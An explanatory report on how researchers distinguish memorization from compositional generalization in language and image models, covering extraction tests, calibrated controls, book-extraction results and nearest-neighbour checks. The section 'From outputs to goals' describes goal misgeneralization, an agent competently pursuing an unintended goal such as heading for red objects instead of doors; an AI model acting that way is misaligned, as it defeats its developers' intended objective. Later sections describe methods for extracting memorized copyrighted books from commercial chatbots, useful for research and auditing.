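# Telling memorization from compositional generalization in generative models, and what it shows about learned goals

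## What counts as memorizing, recombining and having a goal

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, its training data, and then produces text, images or other data of the same kind. It can produce a good output by repeating one of its examples or by combining parts it learned from several. Researchers have built tests to tell these apart, largely because of concerns about copyright and privacy. The distinction also matters for AI systems that take actions, because it bears on how any goal they learn in training will extend to situations that training didn't include.

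This report mainly concerns two kinds of generative model, language models and diffusion models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a continuation whose three tokens get 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A diffusion model usually makes images. In training, random noise is gradually added to each example until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

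*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) notes that image generators have produced near-exact copies of training pictures, and language models have repeated passages of training text verbatim. The same image generators also produce images that appear nowhere in their data. The copying is not too surprising, because training rewards a model for giving high probability to its examples. A model that only reproduced them would, in a narrow sense, have done what it was trained to do. That reward doesn't specify what a model should do with a request unlike any of the examples.

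### The blue ring

Suppose a small image generator is trained on many drawings of red crosses, red rings and blue crosses, and someone asks it for a blue ring. Both the colour and the shape appear in the training drawings, but never together.

If the generator copies, it returns one particular drawing from its training data, perhaps a red ring with the same off-centre position and the same wobble in the line. If it works by lookup, it gives the response that goes with the most similar trained case, so it draws a red ring or a blue cross. The drawing may be new, but its combination of colour and shape was in the training data. Red rings and blue crosses each differ from the requested blue ring in one attribute, so which is "most similar" depends on how the model measures similarity. If the generator recombines, it takes the colour from the blue crosses and the shape from the red rings and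 draws a blue ring.

Memorization makes copying possible. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define it loosely as a model's giving unusually high probability to a specific training example, which indicates that the model has encoded information about that example. The natural comparison is with the probability it gives to similar material it never saw. Extraction means getting the example back out, and it is narrower than memorization because a model can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. Compositional generalization means correctly handling a combination that the model has never seen, when it has learned each of the parts. The blue ring is a held-out combination, a pairing of familiar parts that the experimenter kept out of training to serve as a test.

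*Seeking the Building Blocks of Visual Imagery and Creativity* (2021) reports this experiment with a network that saw the handwritten digits 0 to 4 only in red and 5 to 9 only in green. In 150 attempts at the missing combinations, such as a green 2, the network produced only combinations it had already seen, as we would expect from lookup. But the test was harsh, because no digit appeared in two colours, so nothing in the training data showed that shape and colour can vary separately. The crosses in the blue-ring example do show this.

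In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it a model needs. They trained diffusion models from scratch on coloured shapes and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. With two colours per shape on average, the models got about 40% of held-out combinations right. With four, they got between 59% and 100% right, and with six or more, 100%. The two shapes in the example have appeared in one and a half colours on average, so by these results the generator would probably get a held-out combination wrong.

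The distance of the request from the training data also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) grades held-out combinations by how many attributes differ from the nearest trained combination. The blue ring differs in one. If size is added as a third attribute and the model is trained on small red rings, small blue crosses and large red crosses, a large blue ring differs from every trained combination in two.

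A model that gives a wrong answer isn't necessarily looking up a training example, either. Sethi and colleagues compared their models with a baseline that always returns the nearest training value. They trained the models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, then tested radii outside that range. At every one except the smallest, the models came closer to the requested size than the baseline did, even when they missed the target. When asked for a circle in a position outside the trained area, a model sometimes drew several circles, a failure that is neither the nearest trained case nor a correct recombination.

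### Why a good output does not settle the matter

If the generator draws a blue ring in the toy example, that is decent evidence of recombination, because the experimenter knows exactly what the training data contained. With a model trained on a large part of the web, the experimenter can't assume that blue rings were absent. The data may have included a blue ring, a navy one, or a blue oval that needed only a small adjustment.

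A correct answer to a familiar test question is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached it. Language models can often solve well-known brainteasers, but they could do so either by working through the puzzle or by recalling a stored solution. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of research on the subject, mentions that when someone changes the logic of such a puzzle to make it much easier, models often give the answer to the original. The altered puzzle helps distinguish the two processes because they now lead to different answers. The overview also warns against reading too much into this result, since a model can rely on stored answers for puzzles close to famous ones and still apply general procedures elsewhere.

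A model can also reproduce text exactly without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues gave a language model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it, and asked it to repeat each one. The model succeeded equally often on both sets, since it only had to copy text from the prompt. The outside passages served as matched controls, which are items of the same kind that the model cannot have memorized. Without them, the result might have been mistaken for memorization.

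Even after an item is deleted from the training data, a model may still have been trained on much of its text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a language model and collected the 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce word for word when given the first. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, some remained in the data as shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

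### The verdict depends on the unit

So whether those passages counted as "in" the training data depended on how long a match had to be. A unit is the piece that a model stores and reuses, which could be a whole example, a phrase, an attribute such as "blue", or a small patch of an image. The same output can be new at one unit size and old at another.

Suppose a model is trained on two sentences, "the old dog slept by the fire" and "the cat slept under the table", and then writes "the old dog slept under the table". The whole sentence is new, but all six of its two-word sequences occur in the training set, as do four of its five three-word sequences (all except "dog slept under"). Half of its four-word sequences occur there, and none of its five-word sequences do. One could therefore report that the model copied everything or that it copied nothing, depending on the length of the sequences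 counted.

Real models show the same gradient. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared generated text with human text held out of training. For models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of generated word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, 17% to 22% were new, compared with 31% in the human text. Most generated sequences of five or more words were new, and beyond six words the models' text was more novel than the human text. These models were small by today's standards, and *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that larger models generate less novel text.

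Comparisons with human-written text also need care, because that text can itself overlap with the training data. The Rusty-DAWG study found that a quarter of the documents set aside for validation shared a 50-token sequence with the training data, and 2.4% of them occurred there whole. Some long sequences are also very common. One 64-token sequence that a model generated, a block of code importing Linux libraries, occurs about 213,000 times in the training set, so reproducing it is very weak evidence that the model memorized any single document.

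A unit can also be a grammatical structure instead of a string of words. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no training sentence shares. Yet nearly every word pair in GPT-2's output appears in the training data.

If the unit is small enough, the question of whether a model copies becomes trivial, because every English text copies its letters. This suggests that recombination and lookup overlap, since recombining means looking up smaller pieces and joining them by a rule. The generator that draws a blue ring has still retrieved "blue" and "ring" from what it learned. Saying that a model recombines is therefore a claim about how small its pieces are and how widely its joining rule applies, and a test has to specify both before its result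 means much.

### Systematicity

An older dispute in cognitive science concerns the joining rule. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the words are joined differently. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used such pairs to argue against connectionism, which tries to explain the mind through networks of simple units with weighted connections. Today's neural networks descend from that programme.

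Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Each entry can be learned without the rest, so a student might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity and explain it by sentence structure. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so anyone who knows the rule that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase can form both sentences. If each sentence were an unstructured whole, the link between them would be unexplained.

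Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so thoughts must have parts too. Connectionist networks as such do not guarantee representations with parts, so Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that networks can at best model the machinery on which a symbol-using mind runs. They do accept that learning vocabulary is like memorizing a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". On their account, then, language is lookup for words plus a grammar for combining them.

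The main connectionist reply is that a network can encode structure without giving each part its own fixed place. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that the original argument would rule out every network, even those that implement a symbol system, which everyone agrees are possible. In Chalmers's view, the mistake was to treat a pattern spread over many units as one big unit. In a distributed representation, the pattern for "John" can vary with John's role in the sentence.

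Chalmers backed this with an experiment. Five names or verbs for each slot gave 125 sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive counterparts like "Michael is loved by John". One network compressed each sentence into a pattern over 13 units. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive, without first taking the sentence apart. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all of the other 50 correctly. A lookup table with 75 entries should have done no better than chance on those 50. If all 125 pairs had been in training, memorization could have explained a perfect score. However, the compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the held-out sentences were new only to the second network. Chalmers also concedes that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

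Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already answered replies of this kind in 1990. They said the challenge was to explain why minds have to be systematic, when the same architecture would equally permit a network with arbitrary gaps. Showing that a network could be systematic did not meet that challenge. Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might also have gaps, and that what needs explaining is why normal development reliably leads to a systematic mind. He admits that nobody had such an explanation at the time.

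The dispute continues. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as meeting the challenge. The network infers the meanings of invented words from a few examples and then interprets new strings of them. Of 100 randomly generated strings, it interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to meanings and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. This is evidence against that network and its training method, but only weak evidence against large language models, which learn from far broader data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that modern networks do about as well as people when both are held to the same standard, because people are not perfectly systematic either. They grant that a gap remains, and that a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter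 a language model's response in ways that look piecemeal.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also offer a thought experiment that is more useful here than either side's scores. A tiny language has two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A table listing all four behaves exactly like a grammar that builds them from parts, but only the grammar explains why no sentence is missing. If the language gained a third name, *c*, the grammar would immediately yield five more sentences, while the table would yield none. Telling the two apart therefore requires testing cases that nobody has listed.

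### From outputs to goals

Goals raise the same difficulty. The training objective is the reward or loss that a training procedure optimizes. The learned objective, or goal, is what the trained system's behaviour tends to bring about. The two objectives can agree on every training example and still differ.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give an example similar to the blue ring. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might reliably head for either the door or a red object. Heading for a red object would be goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended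 goal in a situation unlike those in training.

In one respect, the maze is more like the red and green digits than the blue ring. The blue-ring generator has seen a cross in two colours, but the agent has seen only red doors, so its rewards don't show which of the two features matters. The agent also receives no request. "Blue ring" specifies the parts that a correct answer must contain, while nothing in the new maze specifies the intended goal. A goal can also extend to new cases through its parts and still be the wrong one, as "reach something red" does in new mazes.

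Behaviour alone may not show that a system has a goal in any interesting sense. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour from one the system represents internally and uses to choose among options. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching among options, and the objective we can ascribe to it may amount to "behave like a bottle cap". An agent that merely stored a response for each training maze would be much the same. We could write down an objective that fits everything it did, but that would not help us predict what it would do in a new maze.

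A learned goal may extend to new situations case by case or through its parts. An agent that extends its goal case by case treats a new maze like the most similar training maze, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing how it judges similarity. If the goal has parts, such as "door" or "red", that keep their role in new combinations, a modest number of well-chosen tests could predict behaviour in many untested situations.

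## Extraction tests for language models

An extraction test gives a language model the beginning of a passage from its training data and measures how readily the model produces the rest. The standard version, which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extracting books from production language models*, takes 100 tokens of known training text and uses the first 50 as the prompt and the next 50, about 37 words, as the target.

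To score the passage, the tester gives the model the prompt and records the probability it assigns to the true 51st token. The tester then appends that token, even if the model ranked another one higher, and records the probability of the true 52nd. After 50 steps, the product of the 50 probabilities is the chance that the model would write the whole target exactly if it sampled from its own predictions. In practice, the model can score all 50 tokens in one pass without generating any text.

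The probability of a 50-token target is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as those probabilities drop. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the whole target has a probability of 0.61. At 0.9 per token it is 0.005, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. A model is therefore likely to reproduce all 50 tokens exactly only if it gives nearly every one a probability close to 1.

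### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Most published measurements use greedy decoding, which always appends the most probable token. A given prompt then always produces the same continuation, so the test has a yes-or-no result. Suppose a model is almost certain of every token in a passage except one, where it assigns a probability of 0.45 to the true token and 0.50 to another. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the test fails, even though sampling from the model's probabilities would produce the exact passage nearly half the time.

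In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) test Meta's Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model fails the greedy test, but the exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431, so the model produces it about once in seven attempts. Two slightly different continuations have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, which raises the chance of an exact or nearly exact copy to at least 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

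Probabilistic extraction measures how likely a model is to produce a passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) counts a passage as extractable if the chance of producing it at least once in *n* attempts reaches a chosen threshold. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the *Gatsby* passage, 20 attempts give a 95% chance of an exact copy.

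These numbers depend on both the model and how the software picks tokens. A common method samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which gives a passage a probability of zero if any of its tokens ranks below 40th. The effect is clearer in diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that such a model is more likely to recover training text exactly when it fills in the blanks over more, smaller steps. In comparable tests, diffusion language models leaked less personal information than left-to-right models.

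### Early definitions and false positives

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published the first study of extraction from large language models, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in 2021. They called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. They called an extractable string *k*-eidetically memorized if it appears in at most *k* training examples. Memorization is more striking when *k* is small, as when a model reproduces a phone number from a single web page (*k* = 1) rather than a software licence that appears on thousands of pages.

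This definition is too broad. According to Cooper and colleagues, Carlini's team realized that a model will usually repeat a sentence on request, which would make every sentence extractable. They avoided this by using only short prompts, but still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over. To filter these out, they kept only the strings to which the model assigned a surprisingly high probability, using a smaller model or a file-compression program for comparison.

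The problem returned when researchers began searching for prompts automatically. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a passage as memorized if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. They had to loosen the criterion for success somewhat, and the Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark. Even with those caveats, the Brunson result shows that this method can't establish that the model memorized the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

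### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They use the same model, prompt length and scoring method to score both the passages under test and a set of controls with the same source, length and format. For Wikipedia, the controls are articles written after the model's training data ends. Anything that makes text easy to produce without memorization, such as repetition, stock phrases or a prompt that gives away the answer, should raise the controls' scores too. A training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than almost all the controls.

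To make "almost all" precise, they use a conformal test, which relies only on how scores rank. With *N* controls, the *p*-value of a passage is:

*p*-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (*N* + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the passage itself. With 5,000 controls, if three match or beat the passage, its *p*-value is 4/5,001, or 0.08%. If none do, it is 1/5,001, or 0.02%, the lowest value possible with that many controls.

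If a passage wasn't in the training data and the tester drew it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5/5,001, just under 0.1%. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.1%, the tester can flag only passages that score above the fifth-highest control score. For any target rate α, the threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. If *K* is zero, the test can't flag anything, and the tester needs more controls.

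The guarantee depends on the choice of controls. If they are harder to predict than the training passages for some reason other than memorization, the threshold will be too low and the true false-positive rate will exceed the stated one. If some of them appeared in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. The second problem had a large effect for Cooper and colleagues, who found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised their estimate of memorization at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

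The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the actual false-alarm rate for a particular set would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2% in 95% of draws. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 passages that were never in the training data should expect about five false alarms. The tester also has to fix the whole procedure before looking at any scores.

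### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and each target was either 10 or 50 tokens long.

| | 10-token target | 50-token target |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
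| Probability a passage must beat for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the greedy test flags text that the model can't have memorized. For 10-token targets, the floor is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so a study of training text alone would have overstated memorization considerably. For 50-token targets, it is close to zero. The estimate of the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

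In the greedy results, the gap between 7.54% and 1.84% for short targets is much larger than the gap between 0.74% and 0.04% for long ones. But the short test also has a far higher false-positive rate, so the larger gap may not mean that short targets reveal more memorization. Probabilistic scores allow a fairer comparison because the tester can set both tests to the same false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token target must have a probability above 0.95 to count, because models assign very high probabilities to many ordinary 10-token continuations, while a 50-token target needs a probability of only about one in 100,000.

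The calibrated memorization rate is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. By this measure, the longer targets provide evidence of memorization in more than twice as many passages as the shorter ones, even though the model reproduces the longer targets less often. The rate also tends to rise with model size. In a version of the experiment without the contaminated controls, it was 2.74% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 3.7% for those with 13 and 32 billion. At a looser false-positive rate of 1%, it was 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model.

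### Whole books

Courts often care more about a particular book than about a population of passages. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Extraction matters in these cases because it is evidence that the model's weights encode the text in some form. Two European courts have disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy. A German court held in 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training pictures.

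To test a single book, Cooper and colleagues score overlapping windows that cover the whole text, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target. Their control is a book that the same author published after the model's training data ended. They remove any passages in it that quote older work, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. They then take the highest score among the remaining passages and round it up to the next power of ten to set the threshold.

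For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. The threshold was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 per token over 50 tokens, and no passage of the new novel scored higher. Passages that did score higher cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, so by this measure the model has memorized that much of it. The corresponding figures are 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* scored above the threshold, which suggests that the method doesn't report memorization for every book in the training data.

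These percentages have no certified false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and each book has only one control. If that control happened to be unusually hard to predict, the threshold would be too low. But the result for *The Da Vinci Code* doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still passes.

Most of this text would be very hard to extract from the model. A target with a probability of 0.00003 has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 95%, of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. For a target at the threshold of 10⁻²¹, reaching the same chance would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 queries per passage, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if they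 allowed up to five token edits in each target. They propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if its probability exceeds the threshold and it can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward, so the 12.3% figure is more relevant in law. The 68.5% figure is the better estimate of what the model has stored.

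Some commercial systems have reproduced large parts of books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four of these systems, counting only long, nearly exact stretches of text. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. From Claude they got nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. But most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each system, so the percentages aren't a ranking of how much each has memorized.

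### When extraction fails

A model may have memorized a passage even if an attempt to extract it fails. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mostly reflects when it stopped and is little evidence of how much of the later chapters it had memorized. Extraction can also fail because the prompt is unsuitable, greedy decoding chooses one wrong token, the model produces a near-copy that an exact-match test rejects, or the passage is too improbable to appear in any feasible number of attempts.

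A different search method can also succeed where sampling fails. Cooper and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step. Using roughly as much computation as 20 random attempts per passage, it recovered exact text amounting to 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. They therefore treat a score below the threshold as inconclusive and the calibrated memorization rate as a lower bound. The same caution applies to attempts to extract the data that developers use to shape a chatbot's behaviour.

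### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Some researchers doubt that a successful extraction shows memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that a suitable prompt can get a language model to output almost any string, and that a model can correctly answer a sum it has not seen before. Liu and colleagues deleted passages from a model's training data and retrained it, and the model still completed many of them. They also produced this effect deliberately by training models on specially built data, which in one version consisted of short pieces of a target passage. They got these models to complete six passages that never appeared whole in the data.

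Cooper and colleagues reply that both papers count some passages as unseen even though the training data contained near-duplicates of them. A model trained on a slightly different version of a passage from the US Constitution has, for practical purposes, trained on that passage. If it completes the official wording, that is probably memorization rather than a counterexample to it.

This seems right, but Liu and colleagues mostly agree with it, since they had themselves traced many of the surviving completions to near-duplicates. They mainly object to using exact matches of a fixed length to decide what was "in" the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats their experiment with a smaller OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to circulate in many slightly different versions, so deleting one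 exact wording probably leaves many others. The specially built datasets are not strong counterexamples either. As Liu and colleagues note, nobody could cut a passage into overlapping pieces without first having the whole passage, so the information was already in the data.

The sums are a better counterexample, because a model can produce a sum that it has never seen in any form. A matched comparison handles this case by using other unseen sums as controls. If the model answers those just as readily, the test does not count the original answer as memorized. The test therefore can't detect a memorized answer to a sum that the model could also work out.

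Morris and colleagues instead measure memorization in bits. If a model gives a string probability 1/2^*b*, encoding the string with that model takes about *b* bits. They define unintended memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 1/2²⁰, the trained model has memorized 80 bits of it. If both models can work out the answer to a sum, the saving is close to zero.

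Cooper and colleagues compare different passages within one model, while Morris and colleagues compare different models on the same passage. For real text, Morris and colleagues use a larger reference model whose training data includes everything the smaller one saw. The reference model may have memorized the passage too, which would make their measure of memorization too low. A counterfactual test avoids this by using a second model trained without the passage, but training that model takes a lot of compute.

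Morris and colleagues also used their measure to estimate how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalize from, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. So even a model that stores some books almost completely can store only a small part of its training data that way.

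Both sides accept that reproducing a string proves little without a baseline. They disagree mainly about how similar two passages must be before training on one counts as training on the other. This is again the problem of choosing a unit, which no extraction test can settle.

### Functional memorization

Two programs can do the same thing with different variable names, a different order of steps or even a different method, so a model could memorize what a piece of code does without memorizing its wording. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of this.

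They worked with functions, which are named blocks of code that perform one task. They kept only functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, because an owner might want to protect that code. They gave the model a function's opening line, which states its name and inputs, along with some of the preceding code, and had the model write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and generated versions on about ten different inputs and compared the values they returned, any errors, changes to files and messages to other programs.

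A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions. The generated version had to behave like the original on at least 80% of the inputs. Its text had to score below 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. And a reference model, usually a version of the same model from before it trained on that code, had to fail to reproduce the behaviour. This last condition is meant to exclude functions that any competent model would write the same way.

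In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a completely restructured version with the same values. This version matched the original's behaviour on 80% of the inputs but scored only 0.26 for textual overlap, while the reference model's version matched on none of them. OLMo probably could not have produced those values without retaining something specific from training.

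Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions were functionally memorized. For OLMo 3 32B, an extraction test based only on textual comparison would have missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour only the later model reproduced. About two-thirds of the functions that textual comparison flagged did not behave like the originals, often because the overlap was in boilerplate or comments.

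Not all of this is clearly memorization. In the Python data, OLMo 3 32B reproduced the behaviour of some functions but not their wording. For each of these, the training data contained on average 83 functions with similar logic but different text, compared with 14 for other functions. Meeus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that seeing many variants leads a model to store the logic separately from any particular wording. But a model that extracts a common routine from 83 variants and writes it in new wording has also come close to learning a reusable part.

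The reference models don't fully resolve this, because the later models had trained on much more than the functions under test. Some of the difference may reflect better general programming ability, which might explain a routine calculation but can't easily explain the hard-coded city values. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an otherwise identical model that had never seen the function or its relatives, and Meeus and colleagues judged that training one at this scale would cost too much.

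## Nearest-neighbour checks and removal of training data

An extraction test on text can look for an exact match, because text consists of discrete tokens. An image generator almost never reproduces every pixel of a training picture, so the tester has to decide how similar two images must be to count as copies. The usual approach is a nearest-neighbour check, in which the tester chooses a distance measure, computes the distance from a generated image to every training image, and examines the closest ones.

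The simplest distance compares pixels. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between the two images at each pixel value, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, so does the distance. When asked for Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a portrait at a distance of 0.031 from a training photograph of her, which the paper counts as a copy. A request for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a clearly recognizable image of him, but the paper doesn't count it as a copy because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image.

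A fixed limit on pixel distance can produce false matches. For example, two pictures of small, different objects on plain grey backgrounds are close because most of their pixels are grey. Nasr and colleagues found many such matches, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

### The ratio test

Another solution is to compare the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, *d*₁, with the distance to the second nearest, *d*₂. If the model has copied one picture, *d*₁ should be much smaller than *d*₂, whereas a new image will usually be about equally far from several training images. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, describe a ratio *d*₁/*d*₂ below about 1/3 as the usual criterion for a memorized image. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the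 Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, apply the same test to squared distances, where the equivalent threshold is 1/9.

Suppose images have only four pixels, and the two training images nearest to anything the model generates are A (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and B (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6).

| Generated image | Distance to A | Distance to B | *d*₁/*d*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
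| 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The image in the first row differs from A by 0.1 in one pixel, so its distance from A is the square root of 0.01/4, or 0.05. It differs from B by 0.4 in every pixel, so its distance from B is 0.4. The ratio of the two distances is 0.125, far below 1/3, so the test flags the image as a copy. The image in the second row is roughly halfway between A and B, so the test doesn't flag it.

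This test misses copies of images that have near-duplicates in the training data. If the training set also contained a slightly altered version of A, at a distance of 0.06 from the image in the first row, the ratio would rise to 0.05/0.06, or 0.83, and the test would miss the copy. This is a serious gap, because models are most likely to copy duplicated pictures. The test can also flag images that aren't copies. A new image whose nearest training image is 0.2 away and whose second nearest is 0.7 away has a ratio of 0.29, and the test would flag it just because its nearest neighbour is isolated. Running the same check on real photographs from outside the training set, as matched controls, shows how often that happens.

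### Pixels or learned features

Pixel distance also misses copies that the model has shifted, mirrored or recoloured. The alternative is to use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, and compare those lists. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested ten such networks in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. For some test images, they cut an object or background from one photograph, altered it and pasted it into another, then tested whether each network could find the source.

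Somepalli and colleagues counted a generated image as copied if any object in it, or its background, appeared identically in a training image apart from minor variations. Ordinary feature distances don't suit that definition well. A generated picture might contain a car from one photograph and a tree from another. If the picture is very close to both photographs, the photographs must also be close to each other, since the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances to the picture. But a photograph of a car and a photograph of a tree may have nothing in common. The researchers therefore split each image's list of features into chunks, compared the chunks separately and kept the best match.

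Buchanan and colleagues object that using learned features replaces the question of what counts as memorization with the question of what the chosen network's features respond to, which is also hard to answer. Di, Lu and colleagues point out that current detection methods don't measure copying confined to small regions of an image, so the result of a check depends on the unit being compared, as it does with text.

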